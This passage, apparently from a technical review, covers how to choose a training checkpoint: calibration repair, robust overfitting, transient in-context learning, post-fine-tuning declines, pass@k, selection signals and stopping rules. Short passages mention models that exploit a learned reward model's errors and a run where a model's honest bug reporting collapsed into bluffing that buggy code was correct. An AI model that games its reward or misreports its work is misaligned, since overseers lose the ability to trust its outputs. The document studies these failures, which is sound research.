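A calibration reward can lower ECE without helping the model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that RLCR, which uses such a reward, reduced ECE during training but did not improve AUC. Before training, fewer than 5% of the model's answers had a stated confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can only reward confidence levels that the model produces, so it rarely had a chance to reinforce low ones. Adding a round of SFT before reinforcement learning, on examples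 with a wide range of confidences, improved both measures.

### Repairing confidence after training

Temperature scaling divides the network's raw scores, called logits, by a number T before converting them to probabilities. The weights don't change. Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on held-out examples. When T is above 1, every prediction becomes less certain, but the top answer stays the same. For the 110-layer classifier, Guo and colleagues reduced ECE from 12.67% to 0.96% this way, with no loss of accuracy.

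With two possible labels, temperature scaling with T = 2 turns a confidence of 0.9 into 0.75. It keeps all confidences in the same order, so AUC doesn't change. Temperature scaling can therefore correct general overconfidence, but with two labels it can't restore a lost ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change which of two predictions is more confident. Suppose one prediction gives its labels 80%, 10% and 10%, and another gives 70%, 30% and almost nothing. At T = 2, their top probabilities become 59% and 60%, so the second is now slightly more confident.

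The repair also depends on the held-out examples resembling the cases the model will later be used on. Xie and colleagues note that corrections made after training work poorly when the data changes. Ma and colleagues call such corrections insufficient after RLVR. They tested a separate network that predicts confidence from token statistics, and its average AUC was 0.575, worse than the 0.749 from the token probabilities it was meant to improve on. This result doesn't show that rescaling the original confidence would fail.

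### Choosing a checkpoint before the repair

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, divide a classifier's loss into calibration error, which an ideal adjustment of its confidence would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. For the Brier score in the two-outcome case, these are:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in bin) · (accuracy − confidence)²

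refinement error = Σ (share of answers in bin) · accuracy · (1 − accuracy)

In the table of 100 answers, the calibration and refinement terms are 0.0295 and 0.1925, which add up to the Brier score of 0.222. Replacing the confidences 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 with 0.8, 0.5 and 0.25 would remove the calibration error and leave the AUC at 0.74.

Suppose an earlier checkpoint has a Brier score of 0.210, made up of 0.005 calibration error and 0.205 refinement error. This is better than the later checkpoint's 0.222, but after correcting the confidence of both, the later one is better, at 0.1925 against 0.205. A developer who plans to make this correction would therefore end up with a worse score by choosing the earlier checkpoint.

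Berta and colleagues found that the two errors often reach their minimum at different times, so the checkpoint with the lowest total loss may not have the lowest value of either error. They recommend fitting a temperature to each checkpoint on held-out data, then choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss after scaling and keeping its temperature. In their main example, this method selects a later checkpoint than choosing by unscaled loss.

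They tested this on three image datasets, training two kinds of network ten times on each. The method generally gave a lower test loss than choosing by the ordinary loss and then applying temperature scaling. It also helped on most of the 65 larger tabular datasets, but the results on small or easy datasets were unclear. A theoretical study, *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022), reached a similar conclusion about how strongly to restrain a model's weights. Choosing that strength by error rate and then applying temperature scaling gave the lowest test error and very good calibration.

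A rise in ECE is therefore a poor reason to choose an earlier checkpoint if the developer can correct the model's confidence later. Correction works when software uses the confidence, for example to decide which answers to send to a person. It works less well in a chat, where the user reads "I'm certain" and never sees a corrected number, so the checkpoint's own calibration still matters there.

A fall in AUC is a better reason to consider an earlier checkpoint, because rescaling usually can't reverse it. But in the RLVR runs where AUC declined, the earlier checkpoints were also less accurate. If the model will answer only when it is confident, developers can compare each checkpoint's accuracy on the share of questions they expect the model to answer. In the table of 100 answers, the model gets 60% right overall and 80% right on the half it is most confident about.

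## Abilities that fade and errors that recover under longer training

An ability can also fade when developers train a model for longer with the same data source and objective, so neither a new task nor a faulty reward model explains the decline. In other runs, an error rises and then falls again, so a developer who stops at the first bad results keeps the worse model.

### Resistance to adversarial inputs

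An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model fail. A change of up to 8 steps in each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255, is hard for a person to see but can make a classifier mistake a truck for a frog. Adversarial training defends against this by finding the most damaging small change δ to each training image x, then adjusting the weights θ to reduce the loss on the altered image:

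min over θ of Σ [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here y is the correct label and ε limits the size of the change.

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that adversarial training runs too long by default. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, they cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. The error rate on attacked test images reached its low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets.

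| Dataset | Lowest error on attacked images | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The researchers found the lowest errors using the test set, which makes those errors slightly too low. When they instead chose a checkpoint using 1,000 images held out from CIFAR-10's training data, a smaller network had a test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. The error still rose when the learning rate fell more smoothly, so the sudden cut in the learning rate doesn't explain the rise. The lowest error with these smoother schedules was also higher than with the sudden cut.

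Early stopping also largely explained the advantage of TRADES, a newer algorithm, over ordinary adversarial training. Researchers had viewed its published error of 43.4% as a substantial advance. When Rice and colleagues reran TRADES, the error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end of training. Ordinary adversarial training reached 42.3% when stopped early and tested with the same network design and attack.

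Penalties on large weights and standard ways of varying the training images did no better than early stopping. Only extra data improved on it, and adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier while also stopping early reduced the error to 40.2%.

*Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) tested the effect of data more thoroughly, using images from a generative model. The table shows its results for accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images in runs of 400 epochs.

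| Generated images | Best epoch | Highest accuracy | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 55.7% | 46.5% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 57.0% | 50.0% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 59.9% | 55.0% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 61.7% | 60.3% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 63.9% | 63.7% |
| 20 million | 399 | 65.2% | 65.1% |

The decline almost vanishes with enough images. In separate runs with 20 million generated images, training for 2,400 epochs instead of 400 raised final accuracy from 64.8% to 68.4%. A developer who stopped near epoch 90 because that worked best with the smaller dataset would have lost much of the benefit of the larger one.

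Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, suggest that the network loses features shared between classes. Wheels help it distinguish a car from a bird, but they are also evidence for a truck. A standard training label gives "car" 100% and "truck" nothing, so once the loss is low, relying on wheels stops the loss from falling further. The network can still reduce it by relying on features that only cars have, such as the shape of the roof, and by memorising training images. An attack that disturbs those few features then succeeds more easily.

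In the main run, robustness was best at epoch 108 of 200. The network's use of shared features increased until then and fell afterwards. When a second network supplied softer labels, which can also give "truck" some probability, the use of shared features hardly fell between the best and last checkpoints. This fits the explanation, but softer labels also make memorising harder, so the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

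### A strategy that small transformers learn and then drop

In-context learning means using information in the prompt to do a task, without any change to the weights. If a prompt pairs two unfamiliar symbols with made-up names, a model with this ability can name the next symbol correctly.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to label handwritten characters. Each prompt contained eight labelled characters followed by an unlabelled one. Three of the eight belonged to the same class as the unlabelled one. Each class kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either copy the label from the prompt or memorise it.

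To see which it did, the researchers tested it with prompts that assigned the labels 0 and 1 at random, so memorised labels were no help. Accuracy rose well above chance and then fell back, while the training loss kept falling. Training in an earlier study with the same settings had stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak, so the ability looked permanent. Most of the new runs were planned to last 50 million steps.

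Deeper networks lost the ability too. Having more classes of character slowed the loss, and so did making some classes moderately more common than others. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the loss throughout the runs, but networks trained with it memorised few or no labels. The researchers had to stop training at the right time to get both abilities in one network.

A follow-up paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), found that the strategy that replaces in-context learning combines memorisation with information from the prompt. The experiments used a two-layer network and prompts with two labelled characters. By the end of training, the network had learned which label belonged to each class, but it could output that label only if the label appeared somewhere in the prompt.

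Swapping the two labels in a prompt shows which strategy determines the network's answer. The network gives the swapped label if it is copying from the prompt and the original label if it is relying on memory. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, as the network gradually shifted from copying to memory.

The researchers traced the shift to the network's attention heads, which move information from one position in the prompt to another. When the network copies, heads in the first layer attach each character to the label that follows it. Heads in the second layer then copy the label whose attached character matches the unlabelled one to the output. Later in training, the first-layer heads attend to their own position instead of the previous one. The second-layer heads still copy a label, but now it is the one that the network has learned to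 associate with the character.

The second layer hardly changes during this switch. When the researchers put the layer's final weights into earlier checkpoints, accuracy rose and fell almost exactly as before, except at the very start of training.

This shared layer also explains why the network learns to copy at all, even though it later stops copying. A new network learned very slowly on data that only copying could solve, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second-layer weights from a finished run. The memory strategy therefore seems to build a part that copying needs as it slowly develops.

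They summarise the competition in a small mathematical model:

loss = (E_copy + μ) · E_memory + α · overlap

E_copy and E_memory are the errors of the two strategies, and the overlap is positive when the network keeps both. If copying is perfect and μ is 0.1, the loss still contains 0.1 × E_memory, so training continues to improve the memory strategy. The overlap term then makes the network lose the copying strategy. If μ is zero, improving the memory strategy no longer lowers the loss once copying is perfect, and the strategy that develops faster stays.

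Based on the model, the researchers tried to keep the ability by making copying easier. In the original data, the prompt contained a different drawing of the same character, which made copying slightly harder than recalling a label. When the researchers used the identical drawing, copying persisted. It also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network.

Neither study trained a large language model. Natural language has many rare words and uneven word frequencies, and both properties made the ability last longer in the small networks. The experiments show that a falling training loss can hide the disappearance of a useful ability, but not that this happens in large models.

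### More pretraining and worse results after fine-tuning

Longer pretraining can do harm that appears only after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B and fine-tuned each on the same conversations. The checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens then scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, and about 2% lower on ARC's science questions, than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It performed at the level of a checkpoint pretrained on 1.5 trillion. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining had improved the scores on every test.

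The researchers chose the best fine-tuning learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged the results of three runs. But all the checkpoints came from one pretraining run, during which the learning rate fell steadily, so the later checkpoints differed in more than the number of tokens. To avoid this, the team pretrained separate models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens, reducing the learning rate to zero by the end of each run.

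These small models became more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining went on. The same amount of random noise did more damage after more pretraining, and so did fine-tuning at the same learning rate. The benefit of extra pretraining outweighed this damage at first, but in some of the experiments it later stopped doing so.

A simplified linear network shows how this can happen. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first and weaker ones later. Learning a pattern of strength σ reduces the loss by σ², but it also gives later noise something new to damage. If the network uses d × d matrices and the noise has variance γ², the net change in the loss after the noise is about

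(2dγ² − σ)σ

Suppose 2dγ² is 1. Learning a pattern of strength 3 reduces the loss by 9 and adds 3 through noise, for a net reduction of 6. Learning a pattern of strength 0.5 reduces the loss by only 0.25 and adds 0.5, for a net increase of 0.25. Once only weak patterns remain to be learned, more pretraining makes the altered model worse.

As with other forgetting, a lower learning rate limits the damage but makes the model somewhat worse at the new task. In some of the small-model experiments, long pretraining hurt even at the learning rate that was best for that task. The effect may depend on model size, since Springer and colleagues found no such decline in OLMo-7B, which has 7 billion weights, when it was pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

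In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned each OLMo-2-1B checkpoint separately on two chat datasets and had a language model compare the two resulting models. As pretraining got longer, one model's win rate against the other fell from 14% to 9%. They interpret this as growing sensitivity to the choice of fine-tuning data. The win rate would also fall if the second model had improved more, so this is weaker evidence than the OLMo-1B scores.

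A developer who plans to fine-tune should compare pretraining checkpoints after a trial round of fine-tuning, because ranking them by their scores before fine-tuning can give the wrong order.

### Late declines in reinforcement learning

Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *BuggyMLE*, trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO to repair machine-learning code in which another model had planted bugs. In two runs, they kept the difficulty and reward fixed throughout reinforcement learning. One run used easy problems, with 1 to 5 altered blocks of code, and the other used hard ones, with 30 to 34. The researchers regularly tested the model on different bugs in code projects it had already seen.

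In the easy run, the held-out score was highest at step 150 and declined over the next 50 steps. In the hard run, it dropped sharply after step 400. In a third run, which moved from easy to hard problems, it declined after step 72 of the hard stage.

Each test had only 29 to 32 problems, so some of the decline after the highest score could be noise. The sharp drop in the hard run is less likely to be noise.

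Repetition may be part of the cause. Each run had only 40 training problems at a given difficulty, and every step used ten of them. By their best checkpoints, the easy run had used each problem about 38 times and the hard run had used each one 100 times. Results from adversarial training also declined when the dataset was small, but Wu and colleagues didn't repeat their runs with more problems, so the comparison is only suggestive.

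Reinforcement learning may also reduce the range of problems a model can solve when it gets many attempts. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If c of N recorded attempts at a problem are correct, the estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from N.

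Suppose a test has two problems, and before training the model solves each one in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 256 | 99% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for a user who wants one answer, but the original is better for someone who can generate hundreds of answers and check them all.

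Yue and colleagues started a dispute in 2025 by arguing that RLVR makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve but narrows the range of problems it can solve given many attempts. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Tülu 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model, on problems from a mathematics competition. After 2,400 steps of RLVR, the model did better than its starting checkpoint with 16 attempts per problem but worse with 256. A checkpoint from partway through the run also did better than the final one with 256 attempts, so the best place to stop depends on how many answers the developer can check.

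One reply to Yue and colleagues is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. A model with a 1% chance of guessing an answer on each attempt has a 92% chance of getting it at least once in 256 attempts. The starting model's advantage could reflect more varied guessing rather than better mathematics. Grading the reasoning as well as the answer would help settle this. The objection is weaker for programming problems with thorough tests, which are hard to pass by luck.

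Another reply is that longer training on more varied problems can teach a model solutions it would never have found before. The Tülu result is evidence that longer training alone isn't enough, because the narrowing appeared in a run of 2,400 steps. But the result comes from one training recipe and one mathematics test, so it doesn't rule out that longer training on more varied problems would help.

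### Errors that rise and then fall again

In 2019, Nakkiran and colleagues described epoch-wise double descent, in which a network's test error falls, rises and then falls again during a single run. The rise tends to come around when the network becomes able to fit its whole training set, and it is clearest when some training labels are wrong. Fitting those labels disturbs the network's predictions for similar images. With further training, these predictions can improve even though the network still fits the wrong labels.

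This can cause an early-stopping rule to end training too soon. Such rules usually have a setting called patience, which is how long training may continue without a new best score. Suppose the test error falls to 20% at epoch 20, rises to 25% by epoch 60, and falls to 16% by epoch 300. A rule with a patience of 30 epochs stops at epoch 50 and keeps the checkpoint from epoch 20, whose error is four points higher than that of the checkpoint at epoch 300.

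Other temporary declines have different causes. In the bug-reporting experiments, honesty dipped, then recovered when honest answers began to earn more reward than bluffs. In the third *BuggyMLE* run, the team cut the turn limit per problem from 80 to 60. The share of attempts that ran out of turns jumped from 42% to 81%, and the reward fell. The model then learned to work faster, and by the end only 19% of attempts ran out of turns. The held-out score rose from 0.44 to 0.63 at the best checkpoint.

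Longer training doesn't always help, though. Rice and colleagues trained networks of many widths and found that robust error rose late in training at every width, even though the widest networks did best overall. *Better Diffusion Models* tested longer training directly by doubling a run from 400 to 800 epochs. Without generated images, accuracy on attacked images was about 54% to 55% at the early checkpoints, but ended at 46.2% in the shorter run and 45.8% in the longer one. More than 700 further epochs brought no second improvement.

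An early decline doesn't show whether the score will recover, so developers who expect to repeat a kind of training many times may want to continue one pilot run well past the first peak. If the score recovers, they need to wait longer before stopping later runs. If it keeps falling, they can stop later runs sooner, as long as the dataset and training settings stay similar.

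## Signals and stopping rules for choosing a checkpoint

Ideally, developers would choose among saved checkpoints by how well each performs in real use. They don't know this when they choose, so they rely on a substitute signal or keep the final checkpoint.

| Signal | What it needs | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out examples | Reference answers | It can rise while the model's own answers improve |
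| Accuracy of generated answers | Questions with checkable answers, and time to generate | Small differences disappear in the noise |
| Agreement among checkpoints | Questions only | Most checkpoints may share a mistake |
| Training reward on uncertain questions | Detailed training logs | The reward itself may be flawed |
| Periodic tests with a gold judge | Money for a trusted judge | The judge has its own biases, and the peak may fall between tests |
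| None (keep the final checkpoint) | Nothing | The model may have declined late in the run |

Measuring the loss takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate any text. The developer feeds it each reference answer and records the probability it gives to every next token. The model always sees the correct text so far, so the loss doesn't measure how well it recovers from its own mistakes. The loss also penalises correct answers that are worded differently from the reference, and a few very confident errors can raise it even as more answers become right. In the card game with changed rules, accuracy kept improving long after the loss began to rise.

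To measure agreement, the developer asks every checkpoint the same questions and treats the most common answer to each as correct. The developer then keeps the checkpoint that matches these answers most often. This works when checkpoints agree on right answers more than on wrong ones. It would have failed in the bug-reporting run where honesty collapsed by step 20 and never recovered. Most checkpoints in that run would have agreed that buggy programs were correct, so the honest early ones would have scored worst.

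### Beating the loss without beating the default

*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chang, Zhang and Wu, 2026) compared three signals for choosing a checkpoint (loss, generated accuracy and agreement) against the default of keeping the final one. The SFT runs used models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights, each trained on about 2,700 examples. Within a run, the best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 points of accuracy, so there seemed to be plenty to gain from choosing well.

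They chose checkpoints using just over 300 examples and measured the results on separate test questions. The table shows average differences in accuracy across 60 maths runs, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Choose by | Against choosing by loss | Against the final checkpoint | Using all the examples instead of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated accuracy | +0.71 (0.25 to 1.22) | +0.01 (−0.33 to 0.35) | +0.32 (0.10 to 0.56) |
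| Agreement | +0.85 (0.36 to 1.40) | +0.15 (−0.08 to 0.37) | +0.29 (0.11 to 0.50) |
| Loss | – | −0.70 (−1.37 to −0.09) | +0.05 (−0.05 to 0.14) |

Choosing by loss produced a model 0.70 points worse than the final checkpoint, while choosing by generated accuracy produced one 0.01 points better. A study that compared only these two signals would report a gain of 0.71 points from using generated accuracy, but a developer could have had nearly all of that gain by using the final checkpoint without any testing.

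More selection data also helped, but choosing by generated accuracy still showed no advantage over the default of using the final checkpoint. With 32 examples, the chosen model was an estimated 0.31 points worse than the final checkpoint. With all the examples, the two were level.

Selection could still help, since the interval for generated accuracy includes an average gain of about a third of a point over the final checkpoint. Selection may also work well in some settings even if it doesn't on average, but the checkpoint chosen by generated accuracy beat the final one in 9 of the 19 settings and lost to it in 10, which is about what chance would produce.

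The researchers repeated the comparison on 12 new runs with common-sense questions, and fixed their analysis plan before training. With 1,024 selection questions, choosing a checkpoint by generated accuracy scored 1.05 points higher than choosing by loss, and 0.09 points higher than using the final checkpoint (interval −0.06 to 0.22). In another test, with 1,024 grade-school maths questions, the estimated gain over the final checkpoint was 0.35 points, but the interval ran from −0.36 to 1.34.

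Chang and colleagues also measured how much of an apparent gain is luck. They split the test questions in half at random, chose the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. Over 75 runs, with 200 splits of each, the chosen checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to choose it, but only 0.05 points better on the other half, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.34. Nearly all of the apparent gain was selection optimism, which comes from judging a checkpoint on the same questions used to choose it.

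### When there is a steep decline to avoid

Those runs were short, and the learning rate fell steadily towards the end, which probably kept the late checkpoints similar. Selection works better when the differences are large. Suppose two checkpoints answer the same 300 questions, and on 45 of them only one checkpoint is right. The standard error of the difference in their scores is √45/300, or about 2.2 percentage points. If one checkpoint is truly 0.5 points better, the worse one will still score higher about 41% of the time. If it is 5 points better, that chance falls to about 1%. Detecting the half-point advantage reliably would take about 24,000 questions.

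*Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a run with a decline of that larger size. The researchers fine-tuned a 30-billion-weight model to answer questions about images by searching the web. They trained it on about 6,200 example sessions, which they shortened in several ways. The table shows average accuracy on four tests.

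| Editing of the sessions | Step 200 | Step 600 | Step 800 | Step 1,396 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead ends removed | 47.91 | 50.04 | 46.45 | 45.11 |
| Dead ends removed, some steps merged | 47.73 | 47.68 | 47.89 | 48.10 |
| Dead ends removed, more steps merged | 46.57 | 46.90 | 47.22 | 47.55 |

Held-out loss was lowest at step 600 in all three runs. In the run without merging, choosing by loss found the best of the four checkpoints, and the final one scored 4.9 points lower. In the two runs with merging, accuracy rose by 0.4 and 0.7 points after step 600, and Chen and colleagues conclude that developers should choose by task accuracy instead of loss. But the tests had about 1,100 questions in total, so those rises could easily be noise. The 4.9-point fall is more likely to be real, although the researchers used the same questions to find the peak and to report it.

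The final checkpoint is therefore a sensible default for short SFT runs like those of Chang and colleagues, but not for new kinds of training. A few widely spaced tests can reveal a five-point decline, and they take much less work than searching for a checkpoint that scores half a point higher.

### Training logs and trusted judges

Reinforcement learning already produces and scores thousands of answers, so its logs offer a signal that needs no extra testing. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, judge a checkpoint by the rewards on the questions that the model found hardest. They take all the training questions from the 100 steps before the checkpoint and calculate the model's uncertainty about each answer it wrote:

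uncertainty = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token)

T is the number of tokens in the answer. They average this over eight answers to each question, keep the most uncertain 3% to 10% of questions, and average the rewards on those. Each step used eight questions, so the 100 steps contain 800 questions, and 3% of that is only 24 questions.

The researchers tested three models of about a billion weights or fewer, with three training sets and four maths tests. Their method had the best score or tied for it in 20 of the 36 comparisons, but they had used MATH-500, one of the four tests, to tune the percentage of questions. Averaged over models and training sets, the gain over the final checkpoint was 1.5 points on MATH-500, 2.8 on AMC 2023, 0.4 on OlympiadBench and zero on Minerva Math. The gain on AMC 2023 appeared in eight of nine settings, but that test has only 50 questions.

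All these rewards came from checking maths answers. With a learned reward model instead, a checkpoint could score well on uncertain questions by exploiting the reward model's errors. A gold judge can detect this, as Claude Sonnet did with the rubric-trained models, but such judges are too expensive to use constantly.

The way a judge compares checkpoints also affects the result. Xu, Li and Salas (2026), in *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*, used a language model to judge checkpoints on questions about images. They drew repeated samples from about 2,400 questions and measured how consistently the same checkpoint came first. Consistency was 38% when the judge scored each answer separately and 82% when it ranked several checkpoints' answers side by side. It reached 89% when the judge compared only the leading checkpoints,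 in pairs, although the same checkpoint is more likely to keep coming first when there are fewer candidates.

One suggestion is to use separate scores only to eliminate weak checkpoints, rank the rest side by side, and save paired comparisons and human judges for close cases. Removing images whose text was too blurred for anyone to check the answers also helped. The share of checkpoint pairs that changed order between samples then fell from 32.5% to 11.2%. This consistency doesn't show that the rankings are accurate, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would also be very consistent but often wrong.

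### Choosing a checkpoint to train further

The best checkpoint to release may be a poor one to continue training. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on maths examples for 2 or 32 passes, then gave both versions the same reinforcement learning. The scores below give equal weight to the maths tests and to tests of science and general knowledge.

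| Starting model | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 passes of SFT | 9.1 | 17.0 |
| 32 passes of SFT | 10.0 | 14.9 |
| 32 passes of SFT, then repair | 5.4 | 17.5 |

Choosing the model with the highest score before reinforcement learning would have meant picking the 32-pass model, which scored lowest afterwards. It put so much probability on its preferred words that it rarely produced alternatives, which left GRPO with few different answers to compare. On MATH-500, it solved slightly more problems than the 2-pass model with one attempt per problem (15.8% against 15.2%), but fewer with several (27.0% against 30.5%).

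Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity, meaning that further training changes the model less effectively. During reinforcement learning, the 32-pass model had larger gradients, but its weights moved less and its reward rose less. To repair it, they averaged its weights with those of the model before SFT and reset a small set of neurons that contributed most to its overconfidence. This nearly halved its score at first but gave the highest score in the end. However, the advantage over the 2-pass model is small, and 32 passes of SFT with no reduction in the learning rate is extreme.

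*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) reports similar reversals with milder training. In a 12-billion-weight Mistral model, accuracy after SFT improved for up to four passes through the data, but accuracy after reinforcement learning levelled off after two. In a 4-billion-weight Qwen model, SFT raised accuracy substantially but lowered the accuracy reached after reinforcement learning.

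They then tested which measurements after SFT best predicted the ranking of models after reinforcement learning. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means the measurement predicted the order perfectly.

| Measured after SFT | Llama, 8 billion weights | Mistral, 12 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

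Held-out loss was the weakest signal in the study by Chang and colleagues, but it works well for choosing when to start reinforcement learning. As SFT continued, accuracy kept improving but the loss eventually rose, and the models with a higher loss gained less from reinforcement learning. A rising loss can therefore be a good reason not to train a model further, even when it doesn't justify rejecting the model for release. Ding and colleagues similarly advise starting reinforcement learning when the held-out loss is close to its minimum.

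Both of the better predictors have limits. The loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different datasets, because each model's held-out examples come from its own data. Pass@64 does allow that comparison, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.98, but Kang and colleagues generated 256 answers to each question to estimate it. They also warn that the model that improves fastest early in reinforcement learning may not finish highest, so a short trial from each candidate could favour the wrong one.

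Low loss is a less reliable guide when the next stage is preference training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Select Before Use*, found that the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss often led to a worse model. Preference training starts from the SFT checkpoint and also uses it as the reference for measuring changes in the model's probabilities. SFT teaches a model to imitate good answers, but preference training depends on telling better answers from worse ones, and a checkpoint that imitates well may not do this well.

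An alternative, RewardRank, estimates how well each checkpoint already fits the preference objective, without extra training. In the best case, it raised the win rate against a comparison model by 67.6% relative to the baseline, which is equivalent to a rise from 10% to about 16.8%.

### Choosing for conditions that nobody can sample

Held-out examples are most useful when they resemble the cases the model will be used on. Researchers in domain generalisation train classifiers for kinds of data they don't have, so they have long had to manage without such examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) noted that some papers in the field didn't explain how they chose their settings, and so might have used the test data. They argued that an algorithm is incomplete without a selection method, and examined three such methods.

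Suppose a developer has scans from three hospitals and wants a classifier that works at a fourth. The simplest method is to hold out some scans from each of the three hospitals and choose the model that does best on them. This assumes that the fourth hospital's scans will be similar.

A more demanding method is to train on two hospitals and test on the third, repeating this until each hospital has been left out once. The developer picks the settings with the best average result and retrains with them on all three. This requires several extra runs, and it relies on the fourth hospital differing from the others in roughly the way they differ from one another.

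The remaining option is to choose the checkpoint using scans from the fourth hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz called this an oracle and didn't consider it a valid way to benchmark algorithms, since the algorithms are meant to work without such data. When they used it for comparison, they allowed each algorithm only 20 evaluations on the test domain and considered only final checkpoints, which ruled out early stopping. They trained 45,900 networks and found that ordinary training on the pooled data, when carefully implemented, did as well as the specialised algorithms.

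Developers of language models can likewise hold out whole kinds of task instead of random questions. In the card game, testing on new hands under the training rules would have led to choosing the final SFT checkpoint, even though performance had fallen under the changed rules. A selection test with some other change to the card values might have exposed the problem, but it would still reveal little about conditions unlike those held out.

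### Rules for ending a run

A stopping rule saves computing by ending a run before its planned finish. Suppose a rule has a patience of m tests. If the model's quality is flat and the noise in each test is independent, the chance that the best of the first t scores is still the best after m more tests is

t / (t + m)

By the tenth test, a rule with a patience of 5 would have stopped a flat run two times in three. Stopping does no harm if quality is flat, but noise can make a slow improvement look almost flat too. Larger selection sets reduce the noise, and more patience gives a slow improvement time to show.

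A KL budget ends the run when the model's KL divergence from its starting point reaches a set limit. The developer can estimate KL during training without labelled answers, by comparing the probabilities that the starting and current models give to the current model's answers. The right budget is hard to choose because it depends on how quickly the reward model's errors grow.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning shows how much a wrong budget can cost. Suppose a pilot run matches the earlier example, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.3, so the developer sets the budget at its peak of 55 nats. But β turns out differently in the main run:

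| Actual β | Where quality peaks | Share of the best gain kept at 55 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 181 nats | 88% |
| 0.30 | 55 nats | 100% |
| 0.35 | 23 nats | 88% |
| 0.45 | 7 nats | 0% |

A moderate error in estimating β does little harm, but if β is 50% larger than expected, the model ends up no better than it started. A developer who is unsure of β can set a smaller budget or add occasional tests with a gold judge.

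Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a stopping rule that guarantees the true reward won't fall, under strong assumptions. Their name for the problem comes from Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They study small simulated worlds with a finite list of situations and actions, such as moving around a grid. They describe a strategy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions less. Its expected reward is then

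J = Σ (frequency of action in situation) · (reward for that action)

Each strategy can be represented as a point in space and each reward as a direction. The angle between the proxy reward and the true reward measures how much they differ, ignoring any part of a reward that no strategy can affect. The possible strategies form a solid shape with flat faces. Training can move straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, and must then turn and follow the surface. After the turn, the proxy reward still rises, but the true reward may fall.

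The developer doesn't need to know the true reward, only the largest angle θ that could separate it from the proxy. If training is moving at an angle φ to the proxy, the true reward is certain to rise only when

φ + θ < 90°

With θ = 30°, training can continue after a turn of 50° but must stop after a turn of 70°, because the true reward could then be 100° from the direction of movement. The true reward could instead lie on the other side of the proxy, only 40° from the direction of movement. It would then have kept rising at 77% of its fastest possible rate, and stopping gives up that improvement.

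Karwowski and colleagues found that optimising the proxy made the true reward rise and then fall in 19.3% of 30,400 experiments. Their stopping rule prevented these declines but lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average. Much of that loss occurs because the rule guards against the worst true reward consistent with the angle between the proxy and the true reward, although most proxies caused no such decline.

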